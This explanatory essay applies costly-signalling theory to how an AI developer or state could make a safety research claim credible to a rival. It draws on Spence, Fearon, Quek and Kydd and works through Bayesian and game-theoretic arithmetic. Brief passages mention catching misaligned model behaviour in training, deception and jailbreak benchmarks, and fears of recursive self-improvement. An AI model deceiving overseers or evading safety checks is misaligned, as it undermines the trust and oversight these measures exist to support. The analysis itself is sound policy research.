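# Costly signals that could make an AI safety research claim credible to a rival

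## What must a rival believe, and why is the sender's word not enough?

A costly signal is an action that reveals its sender's intentions because a sender with bad intentions would lose more by taking it, relative to what they stand to gain, than one with good intentions would. Economists and scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain how parties with strong reasons to lie can still inform one another. Much of the work on states deals with threats, where a government wants to show that it will fight. In the reverse problem, reassurance, a government wants to show that it will not exploit the other side. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, has applied the theory to AI policy in general.

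AI safety research studies how to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Many of the companies and states that fund it are also competing to build more capable systems, so their competitors may doubt its purpose. A safety research claim is a statement by one of these companies or states, the sender, that a research effort serves safety and is not a cover for gaining capability. The rival is the competing company or state that must decide whether to believe the claim.

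In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with only a less capable one as its teacher. This is a small-scale stand-in for humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. Two of the company's researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance that the weak teaching had lost. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and raised the figure to 97%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the work, Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical.

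Suppose a developer spends $100 million at the same rate. That buys about 4.5 million agent-hours, or more than two thousand years of full-time work by one person. (Anthropic's experiments used small models, so real work at the frontier would cost more per hour.) The developer announces that all of it is alignment research, meaning research on getting models to pursue what people intend. If this is true, a competitor can keep to its own testing schedule. But if the agents are really working on the developer's next model, a competitor that waits may be far behind by the time it finds out. The competitor has only the announcement to go on when it decides whether to speed up.

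### Four claims in one

To accept the announcement, the competitor must believe four things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: that the work is what the developer says it is, that money and computing power go where the developer says they go, that the developer is not hiding anything larger elsewhere, and that all of this will stay true.

A qualified outsider can check the nature of the work by reading the code, experiments and results. This is one reason for interest in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. Checking is hard even with access. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage recalls the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the doubtful claim was about a car, a far narrower technology than AI.

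To check a claim about resources, a rival needs accounts and meter readings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI runs a 20% computing overhead for safety monitoring. A rival cannot verify that figure from outside the company or tell what OpenAI counts as monitoring.

Even complete openness about an announced programme cannot show that the developer has no unannounced one. Brundage thinks large organisations will always attract suspicion, even after showing that some of their projects are harmless, unless governments can track computing power well enough to rule out large illicit projects.

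Nobody can inspect what a developer will do in the future. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the company disbanded the team tasked with keeping its systems safe and trustworthy and gave the members other roles. OpenAI's earlier statements may have been sincere, and the work may have continued, but the change shows how a claim can lapse without anyone having lied. Brundage sets a more attainable standard than permanence, which is that any change in a developer's plans should produce visible signs early enough for others to act.

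The probabilities of these four beliefs multiply. If the rival gives each one a probability of 0.8, given that the earlier ones are true, its probability for the whole announcement is 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 0.41. Proving any one of them completely would raise this only to about 0.51.

### Why the content of the work does not settle the matter

Even if the rival's engineers could read every experiment, they might not know what the developer was trying to achieve, because much safety research also improves capability.

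Training from human feedback is the clearest example. People compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers used this method to convey intentions that nobody can write down as a formula. But people prefer correct and useful answers, so the training also rewards competence, and it helped turn raw text predictors into products that people pay for.

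Interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing internally, could let a developer catch a model that is deceiving its users. It could also show an engineer why a model fails at some task and what to change in its training.

Automated research tools are even harder to classify, because an agent that can write code and run experiments can work on a deception test or a faster training method. In September 2026 OpenAI described how such work was speeding up across its research. It described catching misaligned behaviour during training as part of the same loop as testing improvements at scale and adding the successful ideas to a core training run. Fortune (2026) reported that some people expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design and build their successors, to produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear it.

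So whether a project sounds like safety is a poor guide. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such intuitions with measurement. They took 26 chat models and reduced their results on twelve ability tests, such as mathematics and medical questions, to one capability score, the single dimension along which the models differed most. Then they ranked the models on that score and on a range of safety benchmarks, and calculated how closely the rankings correlated. A correlation of 100% means that the more capable model always scores as the safer one, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to score as less safe. For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

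| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, graded to match human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in research on supervising stronger models | 77.7% |
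| Chatbot Arena | Users' votes between two models | 62.1% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotyped bias | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could raise its score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA by training a bigger model and then present the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. It need not be deliberate, so an honest sender can be wrong about its own research. Work may get the safety label because a safety team did it, a company wants to look responsible, or a funder is paying for safety. Ren and colleagues cite Google DeepMind, which reported one version of a bias test as a safety metric. That version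 correlates 76.8% with capability, and the test's designers had presented it only for contrast.

The bottom rows of the table are the useful ones for a competitor. More capable models did worse on flattery and on weapons knowledge, so a developer that improves those scores has probably done something other than train a bigger model. But the correlations only describe what happens to a safety score as capability rises, and a rival also needs to know whether a safety technique can itself raise capability. For example, weak-to-strong training gets strong performance out of poor teaching, which helps humans supervise systems more capable than themselves but also helps a developer build those systems when good human labels run short.

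The figures are out of date, because the two models with the highest capability scores in Ren and colleagues' list, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, are several generations old. The study also left out interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks, so the claim that interpretability is dual-use is supported only by argument.

Later work has made more use of tests for particular failures. In 2025 Ren led the development of MASK, a benchmark for deception. In an August 2026 account of automated research on alignment failures, Anthropic names MASK and a jailbreak test as public benchmarks for such work. It also says that researchers must check that a fix does not reduce general capability. This is good scientific practice, but it makes the logs harder for a suspicious reader to interpret, because an honest alignment programme will run capability tests constantly, just as a capability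 programme would.

### What a statement does to belief

The rival wants to know the sender's type, meaning its hidden intention. An honest sender means what it says, while a deceiver makes the same safety research claim but uses the research effort to gain a capability lead. Before any signal arrives, the rival assigns some probability, say 0.3, to the sender being honest. This probability is the rival's prior trust.

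The announcement itself is cheap talk, a statement that a deceiver can make as easily as an honest sender. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that explicit commitments to behave ethically cannot on their own serve as signals of ethical intent. She proposes asking how "fakeable" a signal is, meaning how easy it would be to send without doing what it stands for. Cheap talk does carry information when both parties want the truth known. In the simplest game Rosenstock describes, one player sees how a coin has landed and tells the other, and neither has a reason to lie because both gain if the other gets it right. A rival can't assume this shared interest, because a deceiver gains precisely when the rival gets it wrong.

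Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difference exact. If both types always send the message, the rival's belief after hearing it is 0.3 × 1 divided by (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1), which is 0.3 again. Now take an act that honest senders perform 80% of the time and deceivers 20% of the time. When the rival sees it,

$$P(\text{honest} \mid \text{act}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

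The rival began by thinking deception more than twice as likely as honesty, and now thinks honesty is more likely. Its belief changed because an honest sender would perform the act 80% of the time and a deceptive one only 20%. If both types had performed the act 80% of the time, the rival's belief that the sender is honest would have stayed at 0.3, however impressive the act looked.

The rival's belief also changes if the sender does not perform the act, falling to 0.06 divided by 0.62, or about 0.10. The rival therefore becomes more doubtful of the one honest sender in five that holds back, even though some of these senders will have decent reasons. Brundage observes that the information that would show an AI project to be harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

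A second act of the same quality would raise the rival's belief from 0.63 to 0.87, but only if deceivers who faked the first were no more likely than other deceivers to fake the second, which seems optimistic. These numbers are illustrative. A rival has no record of how often liars perform the acts that serve as real signals about AI research, so it must estimate this from what a liar would have to give up to perform them.

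### An understanding that nobody wrote down

The United States and China provided an example of cheap talk in November 2026. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In his remarks, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he shifted from "any military decisions" to the launch of a "major military operation". Neither government has included the understanding in a written statement. China's published account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, but does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026)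 pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

A government that meant to keep humans in charge and one that planned to automate its strikes could both have said all this, since neither would have given up much by saying it. With no text and no definition of human participation, the other side would struggle even to identify a breach. The exchange should therefore barely change how much each government trusts the other. It may still have had some use, since talk can help where interests overlap, and presumably neither government wants a machine to start a war by accident.

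Putting a commitment in writing makes it slightly more credible. Two months earlier, the same two governments had agreed on an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both, with the next exchange due in November. A published date lets outsiders check whether the meeting took place, but a deceiver can attend a meeting to exchange views as easily as anyone else.

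### What doubt does to the rival

If the sender's words don't change the rival's beliefs, the rival will act on whatever trust it already had, and that can hurt both sides. International relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma. One side takes steps for its own safety that make the other less safe, the other responds in kind, and both end up worse off although neither wanted to attack. A large automated alignment programme fits this pattern well. The sender may need it to keep its own models under control, but the rival sees thousands of years' worth of research labour that could switch to capability work at short notice. The rival then builds the same, and the sender takes this as proof that it was right to hurry.

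Brundage argues that without credible evidence that others' AI work is benign, companies and militaries will cut corners on safety for fear that less careful competitors will overtake them. Such evidence would give them more room for caution, because it is easier to be careful when others are careful too.

This argument rests on incentives, and Brundage gives no case of a developer that dropped a safety test because it doubted a competitor. The argument works only if the rival's pace depends on what it believes about the sender, and sometimes it will not. A company racing for customers may hurry just as much against a competitor it trusts. In the interview where he described the understanding with China, Bessent also said that US laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Credible signals matter most to a rival that would keep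 its testing schedule if it believed the claim and abandon it otherwise. For that rival, a move from 0.3 to 0.63 could change the decision.

The claim Brundage wants senders to prove also differs from what a competing company wants to know. He defines "benign" as posing no significant danger to third parties, and deliberately excludes the harm of losing an economic contest. A developer could meet that standard while using its alignment programme to take the market, and its competitor would still have been right to doubt the announcement.

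## What makes a signal hard for a deceiver to fake?

A deceiver will fake a signal whenever the rival's belief is worth more to it than the faking costs. An honest sender makes the same comparison with its own figures. A signal therefore tells the two apart when the rival's belief is worth at least as much to the honest sender as the signal costs it, and worth less to the deceiver than the signal costs it. With V for the value of the rival's belief, C for the cost of the signal, and H and D for the honest sender and the deceiver, the condition is

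$$V_H \ge C_H \quad \text{and} \quad V_D < C_D$$

When both conditions hold, honest senders send the signal and deceivers do not, so the two types separate. If both types send it, or neither does, they pool, and the rival learns nothing from the signal about whether the sender is honest.

Expense alone does not make a signal separate honest developers from deceivers. Take again the developer that announces a $100 million alignment programme, and suppose that a competitor will slow down if it believes the announcement. An honest developer gains 10 units from the slowdown. A deceiver gains 15, because the delay also lengthens the lead it is secretly building. Suppose the developer can convince the competitor with an expensive gesture that costs either type 12. An honest developer would lose 2 overall by making the gesture, while a deceiver would gain 3. Only the deceiver would make it, so a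 competitor that took the expense as proof of honesty would be wrong.

Now suppose the gesture is to hand over a full record of what the developer's computers have been doing, which costs an honest developer 6 and a deceiver 20. The honest developer gives away some trade secrets but still comes out 4 ahead. The deceiver would have to abandon its hidden work or rebuild it somewhere else, and would end up 5 behind. This signal separates honest developers from deceivers, although it costs the honest developer half as much as the grand gesture did.

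### From job applicants to governments

The idea comes from labour economics. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer who cannot observe ability might infer it from education, even if the education teaches nothing useful. In his example, some workers are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else.

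In Spence's model, an employer pays 2 to workers with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* costs a less productive worker y* and a more productive worker y*/2. A less productive worker will skip the education if y* is above 1, because 1 is then more than 2 − y*. A more productive worker will get it if y* is below 2, because 2 − y*/2 is then more than 1. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, and their later work confirms the employer's beliefs. Spence's critical assumption is that education costs more productive workers less. Without it, everyone would respond to the wage offer in the same way.

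Both kinds of worker in this example gain the same amount, 1, if the employer thinks them productive. A deceiving AI developer probably gains more from belief than an honest one does, so the difference in cost has to be large enough to make up for that. If a sender can choose the size of a signal, and each unit of it costs the two types $c_H$ and $c_D$, some size will separate them only if

$$\frac{c_D}{c_H} > \frac{V_D}{V_H}$$

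Suppose being believed is worth 10 to an honest sender and 15 to a deceiver. Faking the signal must then cost more than one and a half times as much as sending it honestly. If faking costs twice as much, any signal that costs the honest sender more than 7.5 and no more than 10 will work.

Spence's example also shows why rivals shouldn't demand ever larger sacrifices. The employer learns no more from a threshold of 1.9 than from one of 1.1, and the higher threshold costs the able workers more. (How large a step a sender should take is the central question in the political scientist Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance.) Signalling can even leave the able workers worse off than if nobody could signal. If the employer couldn't use education to judge workers, it would pay everyone the average wage. With a threshold just above 1, able workers end up with about 1.5 after paying for their education,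 which is less than the average wage whenever they make up more than half of the workforce. An honest developer that its competitors already mostly trust is in a similar position, because once they expect proof, it has to make the sacrifice or be presumed dishonest.

Spence later distinguished signals with a fixed cost from contracts whose payoff depends on what the buyer eventually discovers. Fearon (1997) brought this distinction into international relations in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, according to Quek (2020) in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by publicly making a commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clearing up a long confusion between signalling and commitment. Sunk costs can only reveal what a government already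 wants, whereas tied hands change what it will want to do later. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. He acknowledged that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the model does not seem to apply in every real case.

Fearon's leaders were making threats. A government that cares deeply about a territory presumably gains more from scaring off a challenger than a bluffer would, so it may accept a cost that the bluffer would refuse, even when the cost is the same for both. When a state is trying to reassure others, the deceiver tends to gain more. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that an aggressive state gains more from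 calming its adversaries than a restrained one does, and will therefore match any sunk cost that the restrained state would accept. The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage widens the gap, but even without it, sunk costs of any size cannot separate honest senders from deceivers who gain more from being believed.

### Four ways to pay

Quek noticed that Fearon's two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. Combining these possibilities gives four mechanisms, two of which scholars had not treated separately. The examples in the table apply all four to a developer that makes a safety research claim.

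| | The sender pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the sender does later |
|---|---|---|
| The sender pays now | Sunk costs: the developer builds a safety-testing laboratory and gives it to a university | Reducible costs: the developer leaves a deposit with a neutral body, which returns it if the research stays as described |
| The sender pays later | Installment costs: the developer signs a contract, which it cannot cancel, to fund outside evaluators for five years | Tied-hands costs: the developer agrees to pay a penalty if it moves the programme's computers to capability work |

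Most real signals combine these kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's soil, construction is a sunk cost, and upkeep, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for one NATO base, is an installment cost. Some installment costs bind the sender because stopping would cost more than continuing. Others can lapse, and Quek points out that these may need backing from a tied-hands cost. OpenAI's spending on the team it disbanded in February 2026 was an installment cost that could lapse.

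Quek's example of a reducible cost is a bomb shelter, which a government pays for now and benefits from only if it goes to war. This mechanism suits threats, so Patell and Guest reverse it for reassurance by having a state place assets in escrow and recover them if it keeps its promise. They consider reducible costs among the more promising options but note that governments have little experience with such arrangements.

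The laboratory and the evaluators' contract cost a deceiver the same as an honest developer, so neither works as a signal unless it also makes deception harder. The deposit and the penalty can cost a deceiver more, but only if someone catches the deception. Suppose inspectors catch 30% of deceivers and wrongly accuse 5% of honest senders, and the rival's belief is worth 15 to a deceiver and 10 to an honest sender. A deposit of 100 then costs a deceiver 30 on average and an honest sender 5 (ignoring lost interest), so only the honest sender would risk it. The same is true of any deposit above 50 and up to 200. But if inspectors catch only 7% of deceivers, no deposit works, because it would have to exceed about 214 to deter a deceiver, and an honest sender would not risk more than 200.

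Tied-hands signals depend on detection in the same way, and also on someone being willing to punish a breach. A company can arrange the punishment in advance by contract, but this is harder for states. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. They also cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concluded that fear of such punishment can make assurances credible.

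### CSET's examples

CSET applied the four mechanisms to AI in 2023. It defined a costly signal by what a sender loses if it backs down, and its *Summary of Decoding Intentions* repeats this definition. The definition describes tied hands well, but a sender bears sunk and installment costs whether it backs down or not. It also includes no comparison of an honest sender with a deceiver. CSET was advising policymakers on intentions in general, so a rival would need to apply a further test to its examples before using them to judge a safety research claim.

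Several of CSET's examples of costly signals would be easy for a deceiver to fake. CSET lists policy statements, votes in international bodies and public commitments to test models as examples of tied hands. A deceiving government can vote for almost anything, and a deceiving company can keep a promise to test its models because it needs the results for its own capability work. Large investments in testing facilities, which CSET counts as sunk costs, cost honest and deceiving senders the same amount, and a deceiver can use the facilities to improve its next model. Investment in more interpretable models, an example of reducible costs, has a similar weakness. A sender should recover a reducible cost only if it keeps its word, but a deceiver may also earn the money back through better products.

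Licensing and registration are harder to fake. An honest developer fills in forms, while a deceiver must either register its hidden work or break the law. This difference matters if a regulator looks for unregistered systems. The most useful examples are continuing verification of AI systems and tools that account for chip use in data centres, which CSET lists as installment costs. Keeping such accounts costs either type about the same, but a deceiver must also keep some of its chips out of the accounts. Quek's table does not capture this extra cost because it sorts costs by timing and conditions, not by how much they differ between the two types.

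The separation condition can also fail because honest actors don't send the signal. Rosenstock warns that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success. If opening its accounts would lose an honest company its market, the company will stay silent, and a rival won't be able to distinguish it from a deceiver. CSET adds that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so a state may mistake a foreign company's ordinary business expense for a sacrifice.

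### Quek's experiments

Quek ran four experiments in December 2017 to compare what people believe with what, in theory, a rational rival should believe. The participants were 1,707 American adults recruited through Amazon's online labour market. Everyone read that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each person saw only one of the four mechanisms, described in plain wording, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from costless to extremely costly. In the reducible version, X had already incurred the cost and would recover all of it if it carried out the threat. People rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

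| Mechanism | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 (p < 0.001) |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 (p = 0.035) |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 (p = 0.147) |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 (p < 0.001) |

When the cost was low, only reducible costs raised credibility, by 0.93 points. Average credibility fell slightly for the other three mechanisms at a cost of 2, but none of the declines was statistically significant. This fits Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal can reveal a lack of commitment. A developer that makes a token gesture may therefore gain nothing from it. Quek writes in the abstract that every mechanism can improve credibility when costs are high, but credibility under a high installment cost did not differ significantly from credibility under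 no cost. It was significantly higher only than under a low installment cost, and only narrowly so (p = 0.040).

The case for reducible costs over tied hands is weaker than the last column suggests. At a cost of 0, both versions describe a threat with nothing at stake, yet people rated the tied-hands version at 4.45 and the reducible version at 3.11. The wording alone seems to have moved the average by 1.34 points, more than a high cost did for any mechanism except the reducible one. At a cost of 10, the two versions were rated almost the same. The comparison within the reducible experiment still holds, since credibility rose there with each increase in cost.

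These experiments also used threats between imaginary countries, judged by onlookers with no money at stake. Quek cites a study in which an elite sample responded to costly signals much as the public did, which gives some reason to extend the results to officials. But nobody has shown that the results carry over to reassurance. The experiments also measured only whether people found a signal convincing, and a small deposit might persuade a rival while being far too small to deter a deceiver. A signal can also reflect real resolve but fail to persuade. In an earlier experiment by Quek, with real payoffs, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, but opponents were no more likely to give way to players who did so.

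### Evidence that costs the sender nothing

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can easily issue whatever its intentions, from indices. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as too costly to fake or too much a part of what the actor is. Spence borrowed the term for attributes that a job applicant cannot alter, such as age. Evidence can therefore be an index even if the sender gives up nothing to produce it, provided the sender has little control over it.

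A data centre's electricity use is fairly hard to fake because a developer cannot run its chips without drawing power. An observer who can measure the power can estimate how much computing is going on, though not its purpose. Rosenstock suggests that natural by-products of AI development like this could serve as signals. They take less work to establish than purpose-built signals, but the choice is limited to what development already produces. They may also stop being informative once senders know that rivals are watching. For example, if a competitor counts advertisements for engineers who train large models, a deceiver can hire those engineers through a contractor. Power use is harder to disguise, since a developer can lower the reading only by computing less or by computing somewhere else.

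Verifiable disclosure, in which the sender hands over evidence the rival can check, also avoids waste. The rival draws conclusions from anything the sender withholds. In Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), buyers assume that whatever a salesman does not tell them is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached the same result that year. It holds only if buyers can check the evidence and disclosure costs the seller little. Suppose five developers devote 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of their computing power to safety, and each can prove its figure for free. If a rival assumes that a silent developer is average, at 30%, the developers at 40% and 50% will disclose. The silent ones now average 20%, so the developer at 30% discloses too. That lowers the average to 15%, so the developer at 20% discloses, and the rival can infer that the one still silent is at 10%. Economists call this unravelling.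 The developer at 10% cannot imitate the others because it cannot prove a false figure.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, tested the prediction with 324 people in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could report it truthfully or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones. Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time, but a 2 only 44.5% of the time. In theory a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1, but the average guess after silence was between 2.2 and 2.3 without feedback, and 1.9 when players learned the true number after every round.

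Senders therefore gained by staying silent, because receivers judged silence too generously. A company watching a competitor's secret research gets very little of the kind of feedback that made the players more sceptical. But the players had no reason to fear one another, and a government that already expects the worst of its rival may judge silence too harshly.

A rival would often be wrong to assume the worst when a developer stays silent. According to *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, silence need not mean the worst if disclosure is costly or if the sender may have nothing to disclose. Both are likely in AI research. Evidence about a safety programme can expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. An honest developer may never have measured how much its safety work improves capability, though a less honest one may have avoided measuring it. Jin and colleagues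 cite earlier work on sellers who choose not to collect data about their products so that nobody can ask for the results. They also cite a model in which a sender withholds good news because disclosing it now would make a later silence harder to explain.

Bond and Zeng (2018), in *Silence is Safest*, also consider a sender that does not know what its audience wants to hear. A government might hesitate to publish the size of a large automated safety programme because a rival that mainly fears accidents would welcome the news, but one that mainly fears falling behind would be alarmed. Disclosure also works best for showing that something exists, so it leaves open whether a developer has an undeclared project.

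### When two signals are worth only one

Since every signal has gaps, an obvious remedy is to send several. On American restraint, Patell and Guest think any single measure would probably be inadequate, but several layered together might be enough. Whether they are enough depends on how a deceiver would defeat them.

Suppose a developer accepts a cap on its computing power and also admits inspectors to its listed data centres. Honest developers always pass both checks, and one deceiver in four passes each one. Each check then has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning an honest developer is four times as likely as a deceiver to pass it. If a deceiver's chances of passing the two checks are independent, one deceiver in sixteen passes both, and the combined ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. But the deceivers who pass each check may be the same ones, those with a hidden data centre that lets them appear to respect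 the cap and show inspectors only safety research. In that case one deceiver in four passes both checks, and the combined ratio is still 4, so the second check gives the rival no additional evidence.

A second check adds nothing to a deceiver's costs if the workaround for the first defeats both. Suppose each check costs an honest developer 3 and a deceiver 10, and the rival's belief is worth 10 to the honest developer and 15 to the deceiver. Two checks together cost them 6 and 20, so only the honest developer gains by passing both. But if a single hidden site costs 10 and defeats both checks, the deceiver gains too, and the rival can no longer tell the two apart, even though the honest developer still bears a cost of 6.

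A rival can check whether a single secret would defeat all the signals offered. If the signals are a cap and inspections of listed sites, an unlisted site would defeat both. Another inspection of the listed sites would add little, while protection and rewards for employees who report undeclared work would add more, because a deceiver would also have to keep everyone who works at the unlisted site quiet.

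## How large a first step can build trust?

Rivals that distrust each other can start with a small step. Suppose two AI companies are considering an agreement to use their automated researchers only for safety work for a year. Each fears that the other will secretly switch to capability work, so they try the arrangement for a month first. A company that keeps its word for the month gives some evidence that it would do so for the full year. But a deceptive company could also comply for a month if that would be enough to get its competitor to hold back for a year.

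Andrew Kydd designed his model of reassurance for this problem and applied it to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he concluded that reassurance can work if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The model also gives upper and lower limits on the size of the first step.

### A game in two rounds

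Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, see what the other did, and then choose once more. Each knows its own type but not the other's, so each player is both a sender and a rival. The payoffs below come from *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, in which Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested the model in a laboratory. They call the two types benign and hostile. The benign type corresponds to the honest sender, and a hostile player that cooperates at first in order to cheat later is a deceiver.

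| What happens in a round | Payoff to an honest player | Payoff to a hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |

An honest player does best when both sides cooperate, while a hostile one does best by exploiting a cooperative partner. Defecting is the hostile player's better choice whatever the other side does. Both types lose the same amount when exploited.

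Let t be each player's prior trust in the other. If there were only one round, an honest player would expect 2t − (1 − t), or 3t − 1, from cooperating and t from defecting, so it would cooperate only if t were at least one half. If t were 0.3, two honest companies would both defect, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

The first round gives the players another option. The payoffs in that round are those in the table multiplied by α, the size of the first step relative to the second. If α is 0.5, they stand to gain or lose half as much in the first round as in the second.

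The game has four main equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour in which neither player could do better by changing only its own plan:

- If trust is high and the first step is small, everyone cooperates in the first round. Honest players learn nothing from this, but they already trust each other enough to cooperate again, and hostile players then exploit them.
- If trust is low and the first step is large, everyone defects in both rounds, because honest players are too afraid to begin.
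- If trust is low and the first step is very small, honest players cooperate in the first round and hostile players sometimes do too. Cooperation is then weak evidence, so honest players respond to it by cooperating only some of the time in the second round.
- If trust is low and the first step is of middling size, honest players cooperate and hostile players defect. Each player then knows the other's type before the second round begins.

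In a fifth equilibrium, everyone always defects, whatever the stakes and the level of trust. Kydd set it aside as unrealistic, and so did Yoder and Haynes, because honest players who trust each other have no reason to settle for it. Companies with a long history of rivalry might still do so.

### The range that separates the types

To find which first steps separate honest players from hostile ones, suppose everyone expects honest players to cooperate in the first round and hostile players to defect. Players will behave as expected only if neither type would gain by doing the opposite.

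An honest player that cooperates has a probability t of facing another honest player. In that case it earns 2α in the first round and 2 in the second. Otherwise it faces a hostile player, loses α, and earns nothing in the second round because both defect. If it defects in the first round instead, it earns α from an honest partner, but that partner now thinks it is hostile and defects in the second round. The honest player therefore cooperates if

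$$\alpha(3t-1) + 2t \ \ge\ \alpha t, \quad \text{which means} \quad \alpha \le \frac{2t}{1-2t} \quad \text{when } t < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A hostile player that defects at once earns 2α from an honest partner and nothing afterwards. If it fakes cooperation, it earns α from an honest partner or loses α to a hostile one, and then exploits the honest partner in the second round for 2. It therefore defects at once if

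$$2\alpha t \ \ge\ \alpha(2t-1) + 2t, \quad \text{which means} \quad \alpha \ge 2t$$

The first step separates honest players from hostile ones if it is worth between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times as much as the second, where t is the level of trust. With a trust of 0.2 and a first step worth 0.5 times the second, an honest player expects 0.2 from cooperating and 0.1 from defecting, while a hostile player expects 0.1 from faking cooperation and 0.2 from defecting. The hostile player would do better by faking if the first step were worth only 0.3 times the second, and the honest player would do better by defecting if it were worth 0.8 times the second.

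| Prior trust (t) | Smallest step that works | Largest step that works | How far the largest exceeds the smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 400% |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 150% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 67% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.05 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 11% |

These limits match the predictions Yoder and Haynes list for their experiment. At a trust of one third, for example, the formula gives a range from 0.67 to 2. Yoder and Haynes predict that the types will separate at steps of 0.8 and 1, that some hostile players will fake cooperation at 0.6 and below, and that everyone will defect at 2, where an honest player is indifferent.

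Because 1 − 2t is less than 1, the upper limit is always above the lower one, so some step works at any level of trust above zero. But the range between the limits narrows quickly as trust falls. Its width is 4t²/(1 − 2t), so when trust drops from 0.2 to 0.1, the range becomes less than a fifth as wide.

The smallest first step that works also grows with trust, because a hostile player gains from faking only if it meets an honest partner to exploit later. The more likely it is to meet one, the more it will give up in the first round to be believed.

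### A trial period for two AI companies

This example uses the earlier agreement to do only safety work for a year and assumes that the stakes grow in proportion to the length of the commitment. If each company thinks there is a 20% chance that the other is honest, a trial of 21 to 35 weeks would distinguish honest companies from hostile ones. If each puts the chance at 10%, the trial would have to last between about 10.5 and 13 weeks. A one-month trial would work only if each put the chance at about 4%. If they put it any higher, but below 50%, a hostile company would have some reason to behave for a month and cheat later.

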